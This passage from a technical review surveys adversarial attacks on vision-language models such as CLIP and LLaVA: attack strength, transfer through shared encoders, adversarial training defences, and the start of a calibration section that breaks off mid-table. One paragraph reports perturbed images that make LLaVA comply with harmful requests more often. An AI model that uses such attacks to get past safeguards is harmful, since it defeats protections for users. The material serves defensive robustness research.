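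Schlarmann and colleagues strengthened the method by using a sequence of attacks. They ran Auto-PGD against several reference answers in turn, because a model steered away from one accepted answer may still give another. Then they tried to force the model to answer "Maybe" or "Word", which are wrong for almost any question. To save computing time, they ran a low-precision attack first and used a slower one only on images where the first had failed. On a sample of 200 images at 2/255, an OpenFlamingo model with a hardened encoder had a caption score of 67.9 under an earlier single attack and 30.4 under the new sequence.

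The number of steps also affects how robust a model appears. The attack that made LLaVA output captions chosen by the attacker used 10,000 steps. With 500 steps at the same budget, it succeeded in only 59% of attempts, so a tester who stopped there would have overestimated the model's robustness.

A weak attack can reverse the robustness ranking of two models. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) compares CLIP with XCiT-L12, an image classifier pretrained to be robust. CLIP held up better under a brief attack with the fast gradient sign method, but as the attack continued, it changed CLIP's answer to the class the attacker wanted.

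PGD can fail even with many steps, for reasons that *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* analyses in detail. One is its fixed step size. Large steps overshoot and small ones get stuck, and the best size differs from model to model. The other reason is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Let *z<sub>i</sub>* be the model's score for class *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* the resulting probability. For an image of class *y*, the gradient that PGD follows is

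$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the model is almost certain of the right answer, *p<sub>y</sub>* is close to 1 and every other *p<sub>i</sub>* is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Rounding can then turn it into zeros, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. The model looks robust only because it is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large number has this effect without changing any of its answers. Croce and Hein found a published defence where nearly all of the gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

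CLIP multiplies its scores by a learned factor of up to 100. If a tester runs plain PGD on CLIP and on an ordinary classifier, a difference in robust accuracy may therefore partly reflect how the two models scale their scores.

AutoAttack deals with these problems by combining four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best altered image so far. The first uses cross-entropy. The second uses a loss that depends only on ratios between differences in scores:

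$$\text{loss} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *m* is the highest score of any wrong class, and *z*<sub>(1)</sub> and *z*<sub>(3)</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same and extreme confidence can't make the gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets particular wrong classes. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

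Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one. They designed it for classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so it does not apply directly to a model that generates free-form text. Researchers who attack multimodal language models must adapt parts of it, and their results depend on how well they adapt them.

### Comparisons under one attack and one budget

*Battle of the Backbones* (2023) runs the same attack on image classifiers with and without image-text pretraining, which is necessary to learn whether that pretraining helps. It includes six versions of the same transformer, ViT-Base, with different pretraining. The attack used 20 steps of PGD on ImageNet test images.

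| Pretraining of ViT-Base | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 79.2 | 27.1 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 84.5 | 23.0 | 6.9 |
| 2 billion image-text pairs (CLIP) | 85.2 | 47.9 | 28.4 |
| ImageNet-1k, images alone (MAE) | 83.4 | 50.9 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet-1k, images alone (DINO) | 83.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, images alone (MoCo v3) | 82.9 | 55.4 | 39.5 |

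At 1/255, CLIP pretraining gives 21 to 25 points more than training with labels. This is the best evidence for the claim that image-text pretraining improves adversarial robustness, since the architecture and size are the same. But neither the text nor the huge dataset seems to explain the gain, because all three methods that learn from images alone did better than CLIP despite using the far smaller ImageNet-1k. More likely, something about training with labels makes this transformer fragile.

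Even that may hold only for some architectures. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, kept 55.3% accuracy at 1/255 after ordinary training with ImageNet-1k labels, more than CLIP's ViT-Base. ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, was only four points more accurate with CLIP pretraining than with label training (32.8% against 28.8%). The summary score printed beside CLIP's ResNet-50 doesn't fit these accuracies, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

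The attack is also weak. AutoAttack often overturns results obtained with 20 steps of PGD at a fixed step size. Schlarmann and colleagues measured 0.0% for zero-shot CLIP at 1/255, against 47.9% in this table. Their stronger attack probably explains much of that gap, though fine-tuning on ImageNet and a different CLIP model could explain part of it. In tests on classifiers of car photographs, networks trained from scratch appeared more robust than pretrained ones, but that lead almost disappeared under a stronger attack. CLIP's lead over networks trained with labels might also almost disappear under a stronger attack.

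The result may also depend on how CLIP is used. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compares zero-shot CLIP, which takes its classes from text, with ImageNet classifiers of the same architectures. *Battle of the Backbones* instead fine-tunes CLIP on the same ImageNet classes as the other networks. Fine-tuning may change a network's robustness as much as pretraining does.

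Bhagwatkar and colleagues made a similar comparison for models that answer questions. They connected four image encoders to the same language model, Vicuna, then attacked all four models at 8/255 and measured their accuracy on VQA v2. CLIP and SigLIP learned from image-text pairs, DINOv2 from images alone, and the fourth encoder from ImageNet labels.

| Encoder | Unaltered | One step | PGD | Auto-PGD |
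|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.9 | 57.9 | 31.7 | 27.6 |
| SigLIP | 74.5 | 60.6 | 34.7 | 30.4 |
| DINOv2 | 64.8 | 46.2 | 25.2 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet labels | 68.4 | 46.1 | 22.7 | 20.8 |

The image-text encoders scored higher than the others under every attack, but they also scored higher on unaltered images. CLIP led the encoder trained with labels by 5.5 points without an attack, 11.7 under a one-step attack and 6.8 under Auto-PGD. Under Auto-PGD, CLIP kept 37% of its original accuracy, DINOv2 35% and the encoder trained with labels 30%. On COCO captions, all four models' scores fell from above 100 points to below 8. On VizWiz, which consists of questions from blind and partially sighted people, the order reversed. DINOv2 and the encoder trained with labels both scored 10.2%, SigLIP 9.5% and CLIP 8.2%.

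Given Schlarmann and colleagues' results, the remaining 20 to 30% on VQA v2 probably reflects the limits of the attack more than the strength of the models, so a difference of a few points between encoders is weak evidence that one is more robust. None of the four models is task-specific, because each includes a language model and was trained to connect it to images.

None of these studies tests the original claim by comparing a pretrained VQA model, such as UNITER, with a task-specific one, such as BUTD, under the same attack and budget. They therefore can't show which kind of model is more robust, or whether the difference is large. They show only that both kinds fail badly when an attacker has full access. A good test would attack UNITER's architecture with and without image-text pretraining, so that neither architecture nor size could explain the result. It would also have to attack the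 whole system, including the object detector, because UNITER and BUTD both depend on one.

### Attacks through a shared encoder

Most attackers cannot see the parameters of the product they want to fool. They can still try a transfer attack, which is computed on their own model and then used on the target. Its success depends heavily on what the two models share.

Xu and colleagues used their 100 hand-picked cases to test whether attacks transfer between MCB and N2NMN. Of the images computed for MCB, 79 also made N2NMN give the chosen wrong answer, and 60 of those computed for N2NMN did the same to MCB. These rates are high compared with earlier work on image classifiers, which found that targeted attacks on one model hardly ever transfer to another. Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to ResNet-152, the pretrained network from which both models take their image features, although their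 designs are very different.

Transfer between pretrained VQA models can be less reliable. *VQAttack* (2024) computes changes on one of five such models and tries them on the others. The average success rate ranged from 22%, for attacks computed on ViLT, to 34%, for attacks computed on TCL. Attacks computed on ViLT transferred least well because its structure and pretraining differ most from those of the other models. Attacks computed on the large version of VLMo also transferred less well than attacks computed on the base version. The paper concludes from this that larger models are more robust, but the two versions were compared as sources of attacks, not as targets, so the result is weak evidence of how well the large version withstands them.

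Multimodal language models often use the same encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues altered COCO images at 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave them to LLaVA-1.5, whose score fell from 115.5 on unaltered images to 25.5. Images altered to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. The two systems have different language models and connecting parts, but the same CLIP encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the target's encoder with a hardened version of CLIP, the altered images did little harm. This is consistent with the attacks transferring through the shared encoder, but doesn't prove it, because a hardened encoder would also resist many attacks computed directly on it.

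An attacker may need nothing except the encoder. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, trained 352 image classifiers on top of 21 public pretrained networks and attacked them with different amounts of knowledge. Their simplest method, the backbone attack, ignores the finished classifier. It passes the original image *x* and the altered image *x′* through the public network *f* and uses PGD to increase

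$$1 - \cos\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big)$$

until the two representations point in very different directions. The attacker doesn't have to know the classes, the training data or even the task.

The backbone attack came close to the success of a white-box attack and beat almost all of the attacks computed on a substitute classifier built from the same public network. For one network, knowing only its weights was about as useful as knowing every detail of the target's training without the weights. The comparison with attackers who know nothing about the model is less impressive because those attackers used Square Attack with ten queries per image, while AutoAttack allows the same method 5,000.

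Classifiers built on a public network were easy to attack through a substitute when their developers had trained only the last layers, but much harder to attack this way when they had trained all of the weights. The backbone attack worked well in both cases. Arakelyan and colleagues tested only networks pretrained on images alone, so their figures do not apply directly to CLIP. But LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo use CLIP exactly as OpenAI released it, which is the easiest case for an attacker.

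Adding a second encoder may not help either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built models with two encoders and altered only the image that went to DINOv2, leaving the other encoder's image unchanged. The COCO caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0 when the second encoder was CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 when it was SigLIP. This white-box attack on the whole system was easier than an attack through DINOv2 alone would be, but it shows that one intact encoder can't be relied on to correct the other.

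A task-specific model with a privately trained encoder is harder to attack, because the attacker has to guess at a substitute encoder. Attacks built on a substitute can fail. *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* reports that images altered by the fast gradient sign method to fool other classifiers had little effect on CLIP, though a single-step attack is a mild test. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that rephrasing a question after the attack noticeably improved the model's answers, so an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask is also at a disadvantage.

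However, the protection comes from keeping the encoder private, not from designing the model for one task. MCB and N2NMN were task-specific, yet attacks transferred between them because both used a public network. The developer of a large pretrained model can also keep its encoder private. A private encoder doesn't stop every attack, since Square Attack needs only the model's output scores and enough queries.

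The evidence on closed multimodal language models in these studies is old. In 2023, several teams, including Zhao and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, developed attacks that use open pretrained models as substitutes for a target the attacker can't inspect. Dong and colleagues successfully attacked Google's Bard that year, but according to Schlarmann and colleagues, the attack needed large perturbations. The transfer rates between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are a poor guide to the closed models of 2026, whose encoders an attacker can't download. A low success rate against such a model could mean that the model is robust or only that the attacker chose the wrong substitute.

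## Adversarial training during and after pretraining

CLIP was not trained on adversarially altered images, and LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which use it as their encoder, scored close to zero under attack. Adversarial training can raise these scores considerably. Researchers have tried it during pretraining, fine-tuning or both, altering either the pixels or the vectors inside the model. Only some of these combinations make a model resist image attacks.

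### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classifier can need far more training examples to withstand attacks than to be accurate. Their proof assumes very simple data. Two equally common classes have the labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each example is a list of *d* numbers scattered around a centre θ for one class and −θ for the other:

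$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I), \qquad \|\theta\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \le c\, d^{1/4}$$

A typical entry of θ is about 1 in size, while the noise σ can be much larger. The attacker may change each number by up to ε.

Without an attacker, a single training example is enough for an error of at most 1%. One takes *w* = *yx* as the weights and classifies a new example by the sign of ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, the sum of its entries times the weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over thousands of entries. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by pushing every entry in the direction that hurts most. The classifier then withstands all permitted attacks only if

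$$y\,\langle w, x\rangle > \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In that sum, noise never cancels. Averaging over more examples makes the weights less noisy, and a number proportional to ε²√*d* is enough. With fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d*, again up to a constant, no learning algorithm of any kind does much better than a coin toss under attack. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √*d* is about 388. This gives an idea of the scale, but the theorem leaves its constants open and photographs are not Gaussian.

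How much extra training data robustness requires also depends on the type of data. If every input entry is either +1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds its input to those values can undo any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. A similar thresholding layer helped on images of handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but not on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

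The additional examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into how often the classifier is wrong and how often a perturbation changes its answer. Only the first part requires labels. Web images might therefore help adversarial training, but the theorem is about examples from the same source as the test, which pretraining data usually are not. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also cites a proof that more data can widen the accuracy gap between a robust classifier and an ordinary one.

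In the Gaussian example, plain averaging becomes robust with enough data, without any adversarial training. But for real photographs, even a very large amount of ordinary pretraining is not enough to make a model robust. CLIP was pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs and still lost all of its ImageNet accuracy under attack.

### Noise inside the model

VILLA was the first large attempt at adversarial training for vision-and-language models. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, applied it to UNITER, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They left pixels and words alone and perturbed the vectors that represent image regions and words inside the model. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus two further terms. The first is

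$$\max_{\|\delta_{img}\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_{img}+\delta_{img},\, x_{txt}),\, y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|\delta_{txt}\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_{img},\, x_{txt}+\delta_{txt}),\, y\big)$$

where *x<sub>img</sub>* and *x<sub>txt</sub>* are the region and word vectors. The second has the same form but penalizes any shift in the model's probabilities over all answers, even if the top answer stays the same.

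UNITER-base was pretrained for 100,000 ordinary steps, then 100,000 adversarial ones. Each adversarial step usually computes three successive perturbations and trains on all three, so it takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary step. VQA accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.6%. The average score over six tasks rose by 1.15 points with both adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning, compared with 0.5 points with adversarial pretraining alone and 0.8 with adversarial fine-tuning alone.

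MANGO, which Li and colleagues proposed in their comparison of UNITER with task-specific models, replaces the repeated gradient steps with a small network. The network turns random noise into noise that raises the model's loss, while the model learns to answer correctly despite it. Li and colleagues update the network only once for every 20 or 40 model updates, and regularly replace it with a new one so that it does not get stuck. A training step takes 25% less time than with VILLA.

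MANGO raised UNITER-base's average score from 40.98 to 42.80. The average covers the nine robustness benchmarks and ordinary VQA v2, with the two error rates subtracted. More than a third of the gain comes from VQA-LOL Supplement, where accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 50.0% to 56.5%. That benchmark's questions average 15 words, compared with six in the training data. A good part of MANGO's gain comes from masking rather than adversarial noise. During training, MANGO hides random image regions and inserts blank tokens into questions, which makes the questions longer. On VQA-LOL Supplement, accuracy was 52.5% with noise on the image vectors alone and 55.2% when regions were hidden as well.

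Neither result shows that the models resist altered pixels, because neither team attacked its models. Gan and colleagues left attacks to future work and used reworded questions as a substitute. VILLA beat UNITER by 0.8 points on the reworded questions and by 0.9 on the originals, so it was more accurate but no less sensitive to wording.

There is also reason to doubt that either method protects against pixel attacks, because both add their noise after the object detector has run. An attacker who alters pixels can change which regions the detector selects, or shift its output much further than the training noise did, and the training prepares the model for neither. The benefit looks more like reduced overfitting. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned LXMERT this way, accuracy fell on the training questions and rose on new ones.

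### Fine-tuning CLIP on altered photographs

To resist altered pixels, an encoder has to train on them. TeCoA, a method by Mao and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked ImageNet photographs. It uses the names of ImageNet's classes as texts and the usual classification loss, so for an attacked image *z* of class *y* it minimizes

$$L_{\mathrm{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), t_y)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z), t_k)\big)}$$

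where φ is the image encoder and *t<sub>k</sub>* the text vector for class *k*.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The loss protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's classes, so other categories can become distorted. It also ignores the length of the image vector, which LLaVA and similar models use. Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. It keeps the vector of the attacked image close to the one that the original encoder, φ<sub>org</sub>, gives for the clean image:

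$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, clean images also keep roughly their old vectors, and the new encoder can replace CLIP in a finished LLaVA without further training. Both methods need little compute. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes through ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the training budget after each method's name.

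| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is clearly more robust on ImageNet, as expected, since it trains on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, the two versions trained at 4/255 are about equally robust, but FARE's clean accuracy is seven points higher. The pattern is the same in LLaVA. Both methods raise VQA accuracy under attacks at 4/255 from 0% to just over 30%, but clean accuracy falls from 74.5% to 68.3% with FARE and to 63.2% with TeCoA.

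Later methods try to reduce this loss further. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, warn that adversarial fine-tuning may make CLIP overfit. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) concentrates training on the hardest attacked images and compares the model's predictions with those of the original CLIP. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) aims to guide training with better texts. All three start from a CLIP model pretrained on clean images.

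### Adversarial pretraining on web data

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch. It learns to match images with captions as CLIP does, except that an attacker first alters each image so that it matches the wrong captions. The loss resembles TeCoA's but uses the captions in the batch instead of ImageNet's thousand class names, so the model learns to make a far wider range of distinctions under attack.

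Adversarial training during pretraining takes a lot of compute. ΔCLIP trained on about 5.8 billion samples, most of them at low resolution and with only two attack steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255 at first and 8/255 in a short final stage. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs. By comparison, FARE trains on fewer than 3 million images over two passes through ImageNet.

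Wang and colleagues compared the encoders under one attack at 4/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. TeCoA and FARE are the versions trained at 4/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Cars | CIFAR-10 | Satellite images (EuroSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 0.0 | 94.9 / 0.0 | 61.4 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 74.9 / 42.5 | 37.8 / 8.5 | 78.4 / 29.7 | 22.5 / 6.5 |
| FARE | 70.8 / 35.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 18.2 / 11.1 |
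| ΔCLIP | 74.8 / 60.0 | 91.7 / 88.0 | 95.1 / 68.0 | 37.8 / 5.0 |

The gain on cars is very large, which supports the suspicion that fine-tuning on ImageNet alone leaves models poorly protected on other subjects. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP is less robust than either of the models it is compared with.

These figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, was trained on more and different data, and takes higher-resolution images than TeCoA and FARE. An undefended CLIP-style model trained on another web collection scores 89.6% on clean pictures of cars, 10 points more than CLIP, so ΔCLIP's high clean accuracy on cars probably has little to do with its defence. Gaps of 50 points or more under attack are too large to attribute to these differences alone, but it is unclear how much of ΔCLIP's 17.5-point lead over TeCoA on ImageNet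 would remain with equal encoders.

### Robust encoders of the same size

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, made a fairer comparison. They built LLaVA models around several robust encoders, including AdvXLCLIP-L, which was adversarially pretrained on web images and captions and is the same size as CLIP and FARE. They also included ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer adversarially trained at 4/255 only to classify ImageNet images. Of the encoders in these studies, it is the closest to a task-specific model.

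The table shows average caption scores for two datasets and average accuracies for four sets of questions. Malik and colleagues attacked the models at 8/255 with a sequence of attacks similar to the one Schlarmann and colleagues used.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
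| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

At equal size, the adversarially pretrained encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, beats FARE both with and without an attack. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two encoders learned from different web data. FARE's embeddings also have to stay close to CLIP's so that it can work in an existing LLaVA, while AdvXLCLIP-L needs a LLaVA trained to use it.

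With a ViT-B/16 encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone, LLaVA under attack keeps 13% of its clean caption score and 28% of its clean accuracy on questions. With FARE, which follows ordinary image-text pretraining with brief adversarial fine-tuning, it keeps 15% and 29%. FARE gives a better model than ViT-B/16, but hardly a more robust one relative to clean performance. The large gain in robustness came with AdvXLCLIP-L, which was trained adversarially on web data and with which LLaVA keeps 43% and 50%. This fits the pattern in small image classifiers with short fine-tuning, where only adversarial pretraining on ImageNet improved adversarial robustness.

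ViT-B/16 is far from the best task-specific model, and it was not trained for captioning or question answering. Malik and colleagues also tested three other classifiers adversarially trained only on ImageNet, including the large convolutional network ConvNeXt-L. Before building any LLaVA models, they trained a linear map from each encoder's vectors to CLIP's and measured zero-shot accuracy under a mild attack of 1/255. Encoders with adversarial image-text pretraining did clearly better than all four classifiers, but this test, too, favors encoders that resemble CLIP. A fair test would compare ΔCLIP with the best robust ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet itself, under the same attack at 4/255. None of these studies reports that comparison.

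Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial pretraining on images with text is the decisive factor, and that scale with images alone is insufficient. Their experiments do not support the second claim, because the image-only encoder they put into LLaVA is small and was trained only on ImageNet, so it differs from AdvXLCLIP-L in size and data as well as in the use of text. Separating these factors would require adversarial pretraining on billions of images without captions.

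In one comparison, adversarial fine-tuning undid some of the benefit of adversarial pretraining. AdvXLCLIP-H had only adversarial image-text pretraining, while AdvXL-H was also adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. Under the strong attack, LLaVA scored 57.2 on COCO captions with AdvXLCLIP-H as its encoder and 43.9 with AdvXL-H.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Both teams also trained LLaVA itself on attacked images, computing the attacks through the encoder and the language model together. This helped when the encoder had been adversarially pretrained (last row of the table) but failed with ordinary CLIP. In Malik and colleagues' experiment with ordinary CLIP, the caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the score under attack stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues also report that the model crashed.

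Despite this failure, adversarial training can build on ordinary pretraining, as TeCoA and FARE do. They change the encoder, whereas Malik and colleagues normally kept it fixed and trained only the language model and the layer that connects the two, which can do little once an attack has ruined the encoder's output. But changing the encoder at this late stage can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues let it learn slowly, and the model based on CLIP still crashed. When Malik and colleagues let AdvXLCLIP-L change during the adversarial training of LLaVA, the caption score under strong attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. The encoder seems to need its own adversarial training first, on plenty of data, and is then best kept fixed.

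### The price in clean accuracy

Training on altered pixels usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the training budget (the largest pixel change allowed) controls the tradeoff between that accuracy and robustness. On the 13 datasets other than ImageNet, raising FARE's budget from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by six points and raised accuracy under 4/255 attacks by 12 points.

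The loss is uneven across tasks. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and to 20.7% with TeCoA. This was a much larger proportional drop than on ordinary questions, and it may be too large for someone who needs a model to read labels or signs. The models also described objects that were not there more often. On POPE, a test that asks whether a given object is present, the score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

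Adversarial pretraining makes the loss in clean performance much smaller. In Wang and colleagues' comparison at the same image resolution, LLaVA scores 75.9% on clean VQA questions with ΔCLIP and 76.6% with a version of CLIP, and ΔCLIP is one point behind on questions about text in images. In another comparison, LLaVA with ΔCLIP scores higher than the undefended LLaVA, 74.8% to 71.5%, but the undefended model has a lower image resolution. In Malik and colleagues' comparison at equal size, the loss was 4 points on captions and 2.6 on questions. Neither team trained the same encoder on the same data without adversarial training, so the true loss could be somewhat higher or lower.

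Adding adversarial training of LLaVA brings back the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. The version that Wang and colleagues trained at 8/255 answered 52.4% of VQA questions correctly under attacks of that size, compared with 41.1% for ΔCLIP alone, but its clean accuracy was about six points lower. This may be worthwhile in a system that is likely to be attacked, but in most others users would get less accurate answers about ordinary photographs.

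### Larger budgets and other attacks

Robustness declines gradually as attacks exceed the training budget. Under a single attack, LLaVA's score on COCO captions with AdvXLCLIP-L fell from 120 on clean images to 102 at 4/255 and 81 at 8/255, while with FARE it fell from 109 to 67 and then 49. Models trained with small budgets retain less robustness against larger attacks. *TIMA* (2024) studies larger attacks on models trained at 1/255, and FARE trained at 2/255 loses more than half of its robust accuracy when the attacker's budget doubles.

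At 8/255, switching from the single attack to the stronger sequence reduced FARE's average caption score from 39 to 13. AdvXLCLIP-L's score fell from 64 to 42, so it remained the more robust encoder under the stronger attack. Carlini-Wagner attacks gave results similar to those of the single attack, but they also follow the model's gradients, so they are not a very different test.

Results on attacks that force a chosen sentence are less consistent. At 4/255, TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP blocked every attempt that Wang and colleagues made. At 16/255, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time against FARE, 27% against TeCoA and 3% against a ΔCLIP-based LLaVA trained at 8/255, though each figure comes from only 60 attempts. At 8/255, Wang and colleagues broke FARE in fewer than 2% of attempts with 5,000 attack steps, whereas most of Malik and colleagues' attempts succeeded with 10,000 steps. The shorter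 attack probably explains part of Wang and colleagues' low success rate, though the encoders also had different resolutions.

This attack may also have a low success rate because the model is useless. A model that always produced the same caption, for example, would be safe from it. TeCoA resisted forced sentences better than FARE at 16/255, but its captions were the least accurate among the robust models at 4/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA partly ignores the image.

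Robust encoders also help against images designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tested 40 such requests. Without an attack, the undefended LLaVA complied with 12 and the FARE version with 13. When the attack changed the image by 16/255, they complied with 24 and 15 respectively, and at 64/255 with 36 and 23. FARE blocked much of the attack's effect but did not make the model refuse more often when there was no attack. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

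Defences that leave the model unchanged need less computation but have done less well. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that stating in LLaVA's prompt that an image might have been tampered with, or even adding a random sentence, improved its captions under attack. Malik and colleagues later found that such prompt changes helped undefended models only marginally under the stronger sequence of attacks. Adding random noise to the image worked much better, and brought undefended models close to robust ones even when the attacker allowed for noise. But it failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, so it cannot replace a robust encoder in a white-box setting.

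All the pixel-based defences protect only the image. Schlarmann et al. and Wang et al. both leave attacks on text to later work, so it is unknown how far these encoders would help against attacks such as Co-Attack, which change the image and text together.

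## Calibration of image classifiers built from image-text models

CLIP can mislead people even without an attack if it assigns too much confidence to wrong answers. Papers differ on whether CLIP is well calibrated, partly because they tested different versions of it and partly because they compared it with different baselines. This section gives expected calibration error (ECE) as a percentage, so 0.05 appears as 5%.

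### From similarities to confidence

Suppose CLIP compares the kitchen photograph with three class names and finds cosine similarities of 0.27 for "a kitchen", 0.25 for "a bathroom" and 0.24 for "an office". Softmax would turn these into probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that raw similarities give such nearly uniform probabilities, which are useless as confidence estimates. CLIP therefore multiplies the similarities by a scale learned in pretraining, which is 100 in the standard version. This gives scores of 27, 25 and 24 and probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. With a scale of 50, the probability of "a kitchen" would be only 63%.

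The list of class names affects CLIP's confidence just as much. Adding "a kitchenette", with a similarity of 0.265, lowers its confidence in "a kitchen" from 84% to 56% for the same photograph. Removing "a kitchen" from the original list makes CLIP 73% confident that the room is a bathroom. CLIP scores each name only relative to the others on the list, so it can be confident in a wrong answer when the right one is missing.

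The wording around the class name, called the prompt, also changes the text vectors and therefore the confidence. *SoC* (2026) reports large differences in ECE across 18 prompts. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared one prompt, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, with the usual set of 80 prompts. The single prompt gave lower accuracy but a lower calibration error.

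### Why classifiers become overconfident

Most classifiers learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right class. This loss is 0.105 at a probability of 90% and 0.010 at 99%, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. The extra confidence harms calibration on new images, where the network makes mistakes.

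Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at classifying but worse at estimating probabilities. They also found higher ECEs in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalization (a technique that stabilizes training) and in networks with little weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They do not claim to have proved that any of these factors causes overconfidence.

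CLIP's pretraining loss is a cross-entropy with the captions in each batch as the classes, so the scale it learns for its similarity scores may not suit a classifier with only three classes, such as the names of three rooms.

### Temperature scaling on a small example

Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a number *T*. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. The right *T* is the one that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled images that the model did not train on.

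Suppose ten such photographs all get the scores 27, 25 and 24, and seven show kitchens, two show bathrooms and one shows an office. CLIP labels all ten "a kitchen" with 84% confidence, and 70% of those labels are correct.

| *T* | Kitchen | Bathroom | Office | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
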